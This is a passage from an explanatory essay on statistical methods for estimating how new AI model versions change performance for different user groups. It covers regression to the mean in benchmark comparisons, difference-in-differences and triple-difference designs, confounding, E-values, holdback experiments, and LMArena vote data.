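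The finding about difficulty does not hold up. Among the questions with the lowest scores from Llama 3, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those with the highest scores, 105 got worse and none improved. This is partly because a score of zero can't fall. The analysis also left out questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question Llama 3 always got wrong could be included only if Llama 3.1 sometimes got it right.

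Cacioli recognises that the pattern fits regression to the mean. Luck in the runs can't explain all of it, because two halves of the same model's runs agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.97 to 0.996. But versions that reliably know different things produce the same pattern, as in the example with 600 right answers each. The changes in the two families were also almost unrelated (r = 0.11). If hard questions in general had become easier for new models, both families should have improved on many of the same questions.

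An analyst could run a fairer test on the same data by using Qwen 2.5's scores to sort the questions into easy and hard, then comparing Llama's gains on the two groups. Luck in Llama 3's runs and gaps peculiar to its knowledge would then not affect which questions count as hard.

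## When users or dates decided who got which version

Test questions measure what each version can do, but not how it affected its users. To study those effects, a developer often has only a usage log, in which each person had one version at a time and versions were not assigned at random.

| How people got the new version | How the developer measures a group's gain | Why the result is biased |
|---|---|---|
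| Everyone switched on the release date | Success after the release minus success before it | Success might have changed anyway |
| Users chose whether to switch | Success of those who switched minus success of those who didn't | People who switch differ from people who don't |
| The developer released it by region or price plan | Change in success where it was released minus change elsewhere | The two places might have changed differently anyway |

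The *bias* is the gain the developer would have measured if the new version had been identical to the old one. Random assignment makes the bias zero on average.

### Why equal bias cancels

Suppose everyone switched on the release date. To separate the true gain from the bias, add and subtract the success rate that a group would have had after that date with the old version:

measured gain = (after, new version − after, old version) + (after, old version − before, old version) = true gain + bias

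Subtracting one group's measured gain from the other's gives:

measured difference in gain = true difference + (bias in one group − bias in the other)

A bias therefore cancels if it is the same size in both groups, however large it is. This is also true for the other two rows of the table.

Suppose the new version truly adds 4 points for everyone, and half the users are students and half are professionals. After the release, some people's tasks become 5 points easier for reasons that have nothing to do with the new version:

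| Whose tasks became easier | Students' measured gain | Professionals' measured gain | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only students' | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Both groups' | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

If only the students' tasks become easier, the interaction estimated from the log is 5 points, though the true one is zero. The estimated interaction is correct if both groups' tasks become easier, but the estimated average gain is then more than double the true gain.

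*Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group* (Shahn, 2023) gives a short proof of this result. The proof assumes *subgroup parallel trends*, meaning that without the change, average outcomes would have moved by the same amount in both groups. Shahn calls this assumption extremely strong and untestable, but no stronger than the one behind ordinary comparisons of a treated and an untreated group over time.

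*Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (Shahn and Hatfield, 2024) uses a study of childhood vaccination as an example. The COVID-19 pandemic affected every country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The study found that countries with broad health coverage avoided a 1.14% fall in vaccination (95% interval 0.39% to 1.90%). If the two groups of countries would have followed parallel trends without the pandemic, this estimates how much the pandemic's effect differed between them, but not how large it was in either group.

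An AI developer faces the same limit. Measured gains of 9 and 4 points could reflect true gains of 5 and 0, or true losses of 1 and 6. Even if the trends were parallel, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the new version made anyone worse off.

When the groups start at different levels, the bias also cancels on only one scale. Suppose that, without any new version, students would have gone from 40% to 50% and professionals from 80% to 90%. The bias is 10 percentage points in both groups, so it cancels on that scale. But the odds ratios are 1.5 and 2.25, so a logistic regression would show a false interaction in favour of professionals. Outside events may not affect both groups equally in percentage points, even if that is the right scale for deciding who should get the new version.

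### Using earlier periods to check the trends

The usual check is whether the two groups' outcomes followed parallel trends before the release. Shahn and Hatfield point out that this check is also possible here, with the same weaknesses it has in ordinary comparisons over time.

One weakness of checking for a difference in earlier trends is low power. If the estimated difference has a standard error of 3 points, the check will miss a true difference of 5 points about 60% of the time, so the developer should look at the whole confidence interval, not just the p-value.

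The earlier period also needs to be comparable to the release period. If the release came in September, parallel trends from May to July are weak evidence that students and professionals would have stayed parallel without it, because students' tasks change when term starts. The previous September is a better comparison. If students' success rose by 5 points more than professionals' that month, the developer can subtract those 5 points from this year's difference, assuming the same change would have happened this year without the release. Developers who release new versions every few months may have no comparable period without a release.

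The people in the log can also change. A release attracts press coverage and new users, and if many of the newcomers are students with simple homework questions, students' average success will rise even if nobody does better. The developer can avoid this by following only people who were active before the release and grouping them by the subgroup recorded at that time. The result then applies only to existing users.

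### Releases by region or price plan

A region that still has the old version can show how the groups would have changed anyway. Suppose students' tasks become 5 points easier in both regions:

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Change where the new version was released | 9 | 4 |
| Change where it was not | 5 | 0 |
| Measured gain | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting the second row from the first removes the false interaction. Economists call the difference between the two measured gains a *triple difference*. The regions don't have to follow the same trend, but according to *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026), any bias in one of the two comparisons has to affect the other equally. This condition would fail if the developer released the version in Britain in September and used Australia for comparison, because the Australian academic year starts at a different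 time. With only one region of each kind, a local event such as a national exam could also create a false interaction, and adding users would not reveal it.

People can change price plans to get the new version, so the developer should classify users by the plan they had before the announcement.

The simple subtraction can also be badly biased when the trends are parallel only after adjusting for other characteristics, as *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) shows. Releasing the version in different regions on several dates also requires a different calculation.

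### When users choose the new version

Suppose skilled users succeed 20 points more often than other users with either version, and the log does not record skill. Among native speakers, 70% of those who switch are skilled, compared with 40% of those who don't. The bias in their measured gain is then 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. Whether it creates a false interaction depends on the non-native speakers:

| Non-native speakers | Their bias (points) | False interaction (points) |
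|---|---|---|
| Same as native speakers | 6 | 0 |
| Same shares of skilled users, but skill adds only 10 points | 3 | 3 |
| Skill adds 20 points, but 55% are skilled whether or not they switch | 0 | 6 |

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes when such a hidden factor does not bias the interaction estimate. In this example, language must be unrelated to switching, and skill must have the same effect in both language groups on the scale the test uses. *Robustness of Measures of Interaction to Unmeasured Confounding* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele, 2012) gives exact conditions for interactions measured as differences, ratios and odds ratios.

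A developer can easily check whether both language groups switched at the same rate, but equal rates don't rule out a false interaction. In the last row of the table, the false interaction would still be 6 points if half of each language group had switched. Skilled people also have to be equally overrepresented among those who switch in both groups.

### Adjusting for recorded differences

If the log records skill, for example as success in the month before the release, the developer can remove the bias by weighting. Among native speakers who didn't switch, each skilled user gets a weight of 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 and each of the rest gets 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. The weighted group is then 70% skilled, like the group that switched. The developer has to calculate weights separately for each language group, because the reasons for switching may differ between groups.

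This gives the right gain in each group if the log records everything that affects both switching and success. Estimating the interaction requires a slightly weaker assumption, because any remaining bias can cancel if it is equal in both groups.

Adjustment can also change the question. Suppose everyone switched on the release date, and coding tasks became 10 points easier for everybody at the same time. Coding makes up 60% of students' tasks and 20% of professionals'. The true gains are:

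| | Coding | Other tasks | Average over the group's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Professionals | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |

The unadjusted log shows a difference of 7.2 points instead of 3.2 because students do more of the tasks that became easier. Comparing the groups on the same mix of tasks removes this bias. If both groups did 40% coding, the log would correctly show that students gain 1.6 points more.

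But the developer may want the 3.2, which measures what each group gains on the tasks it actually brings. Bonander (2026), in *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata*, proves that this kind of difference generally can't be recovered from such data. The difference depends on how much easier coding became, and the developer can't separate that from the new version's effect using the log. One solution is to estimate the average gain on coding and on other tasks from a separate comparison.

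*Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (Leventer, 2025) finds the same problem in releases by region. In one example, the true effect is 1 unit larger in one group, but adjusting within each group and then subtracting gives a difference of −1. The mistake may be common, since 73% of 66 well-cited triple-difference studies included control variables.

### How much hidden bias would explain the result

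A developer can never be sure the log records everything important, but can calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. *Sensitivity analysis for interactions under unmeasured confounding* (VanderWeele, Mukherjee and Chen, 2012) gives formulas for this, for both differences and ratios.

In the simplest case, the arithmetic is the same as in the skill example. Suppose users chose their version, and native speakers appear to gain 4 points more than other users. Suppose also that skilled users succeed 20 points more often than less skilled ones. For skill to explain the whole difference, the gap in the share of skilled users between those who switched and those who didn't would have to be 20 percentage points wider among native speakers. The developer can compare this with characteristics in the log. If the gap in past success or experience is only 3 points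 wider among native speakers, a hidden gap of 20 is less plausible, though not impossible.

Mathur, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction*, summarise the required strength in one number. If R is the ratio of the two groups' risk ratios, arranged so that it is above 1, the *E-value* is:

E = √R + √(R − √R)

To explain away the interaction, a hidden factor needs at least one association of strength E or more, with the treatment or the outcome, in at least one group. In the paper's example, low education multiplied the risk of dementia by 3.78 in women and 1.09 in men, so R, the ratio of the two, is 3.47 and E is 3.13. For the confidence interval to include no difference, the association would need a strength of only 1.49.

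Differences between AI versions are usually much easier to explain away. Suppose a very large log showed the same success rates as the original language example, rising from 60% to 66% for native speakers and from 60% to 62% for non-native speakers. R is then 1.10/1.033, or about 1.06, and E is about 1.2. In the worst case, where the bias raises one group's measured gain and lowers the other's, a factor that makes success 1.2 times as likely and is 1.2 times as common among those who switch could be enough to produce the difference. If the bias has the same direction in both groups, the required strength rises to about 1.3, which is still weak.

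### Keeping some users on the old version

The most reliable remedy is a *holdback*, in which the developer releases the new version to almost everyone but keeps a randomly chosen share of users on the old one. This is a randomised trial with arms of unequal size, so the tests for trials apply without assumptions about trends or hidden factors.

With a 1% holdback and two groups of equal size, detecting a 4-point difference in gain with 80% power takes about 466,000 users, of whom about 4,700 keep the old version. An even split would take only 18,400 users, but 9,200 of them would keep the old version. If one group makes up only 10% of users, a 1% holdback takes about 1.3 million users, including about 13,000 on the old version. The developer can reduce these numbers by holding back a larger share of the small group.

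*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It describes long-term holdbacks as the gold standard for measuring long-term effects, but platforms usually reserve them for their most important changes because maintaining two systems takes work and some users have to go without a better product. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, advises using long holdbacks only with a clear goal, because teams often leave them running and then end them without learning anything.

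Sigerson and colleagues also cite a comparison between a 21-month randomised experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, and a range of methods that did not use the random assignment. Those methods were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong, even with detailed controls.

A holdback may not need to last long. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But this figure concerns overall effects, and a difference between novices and experts could take longer to appear if novices need time to learn what the new version can do. If everyone else receives three more releases during a long holdback, the experiment also ends up measuring the combined effect of all the releases, not just the first.

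Even a holdback too small for an interaction test can be useful. About 1,200 people on the old version, out of about 117,000 users, are enough to detect an overall gain of 4 points. Bonander shows how to combine such an overall estimate with before-and-after changes in each group:

group's gain = overall gain + (group's measured change − average measured change)

If students and professionals both improved by 9 points and the holdback shows an overall gain of 4, the formula correctly gives 4 points for each group. But if only the students' tasks became easier, so that students improved by 9 points and professionals by 4, the formula gives gains of 6.5 and 1.5 instead of 4 for each. The holdback corrects the average, but the estimated difference between the groups still depends on the parallel trends assumption.

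### Google's estimator

Some developers give everyone the new version at once, leaving no group on the old version for comparison. For such cases, Tribbia (2026), in the Google paper *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes using differences in how much a new version improves at different tasks. There is good evidence that improvements are uneven. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, examined updates to six commercial AI services and found 63 subsets of the data on which an update made results worse despite improving them overall. For example, Google's image tagger became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognising people in black-and-white pictures.

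Tribbia wants to know whether better answers make people use a system more. The method has four steps:

1. Rate the quality of each version in each category of task, such as coding or creative writing.
2. Record how each user divides their use among the categories during the first seven weeks, and keep these shares fixed.
3. Multiply the shares by the ratings to get the quality each user should experience. With ratings of 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for writing, someone who does 80% coding gets 4.28 and someone who does 80% writing gets 3.90.
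4. Subtract the average for all users of the same version, and test whether people with higher values are more active. The model also adjusts for the version, the week, the type of subscription and earlier activity.

Fixing the shares matters because people may do more coding after a version gets better at it. Comparing users of the same version removes anything that affects all of them equally, such as an advertising campaign. For the same reason, the method can't detect an improvement that is equal in every category.

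Like any before-and-after comparison of groups, the method assumes that the groups' activity would otherwise have followed the same trend. If programmers become more active for a reason unrelated to quality, the method will still attribute the increase to quality. Tribbia states this assumption clearly, and gives programmers and creative writers as an example of groups whose trends might differ.

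Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions. The table compares the estimates with the true effects built into the simulation. The correction accounts for error in measuring how people divide their use.

| Outcome | True effect | Estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Leaving the service | −0.60 | −0.82 | −0.95 |
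| Session length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For days active, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect before correction, depending on the statistical model. It recovered 63% when the version was left out and 62% when the shares could change over time. These results show that fixing the shares and comparing users within versions can help. But the correction improved only one of the three estimates, and a developer with real data would not know which ones to correct.

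The simulation does not test the main assumption, because the simulated users had no hidden reason to differ in activity by type of task. Tribbia also shuffled the quality values among users of the same version and found no effect, as expected. But shuffling breaks the links between quality and both activity and hidden factors, so it cannot reveal a hidden factor.

The simulated versions also improved by similar amounts at coding and creative writing. Coding was rated 0.71 points above creative writing in the first version and 0.64 points above it in the last. With such data, the method mostly measures differences between people who code and people who write, rather than changes in each group's activity after a release. A developer with real data would therefore have to rule out lasting differences between these groups as well as different trends. Tribbia lists a real-world application as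 the next step. A good test would apply the method to a release that also had a holdback and compare its estimate with the holdback's.

Even if the method works, it estimates only how activity responds to quality across all users. It does not test whether that response differs between groups or whether more active users are better off.

### Public voting sites

On public voting sites such as LMArena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one. The visitor doesn't choose the models, so enthusiasm for a new version can't determine who gets it. In direct votes between an old and a new version, each voter sees both versions answer the same prompt, so a difference in the new version's win rate between coding and other prompts is not caused by different people using each version.

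This protection is weaker when the two versions have rarely been compared directly and the analysis relies on votes comparing each with other models. If most of the old version's votes came in April and most of the new one's in July, changes in the visitors or their prompts can bias the result, as in any before-and-after comparison.

Each pair of models also gets few direct votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Those models form 1,378 possible pairs, with an average of 98 votes each. If 30% of a pair's votes were on coding prompts, the difference between the new version's win rates on coding and other prompts would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, even without ties.

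The visitors and their prompts are not a random sample of AI users and their prompts. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and one question, about the number of r's in "strawberry", appeared 205 times. A developer can reweight the votes to match its users' mix of tasks, and Jung and colleagues built a tool for this. But reweighting assumes that visitors who ask about law, for example, judge the answers as the developer's own users who ask about law would. HUMAINE avoids part of this problem by recruiting people from specified groups.

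Some votes contain almost no information. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and visitors chose a winner in 79% of these cases, although the answers often barely differed. Such votes can create a false interaction if they are more common in one slice. Suppose visitors who compare the answers prefer the new version 60% of the time in every slice. If a fifth of the votes in one slice are arbitrary, the new version will win only 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% there, compared with 60% in a slice with no arbitrary votes.
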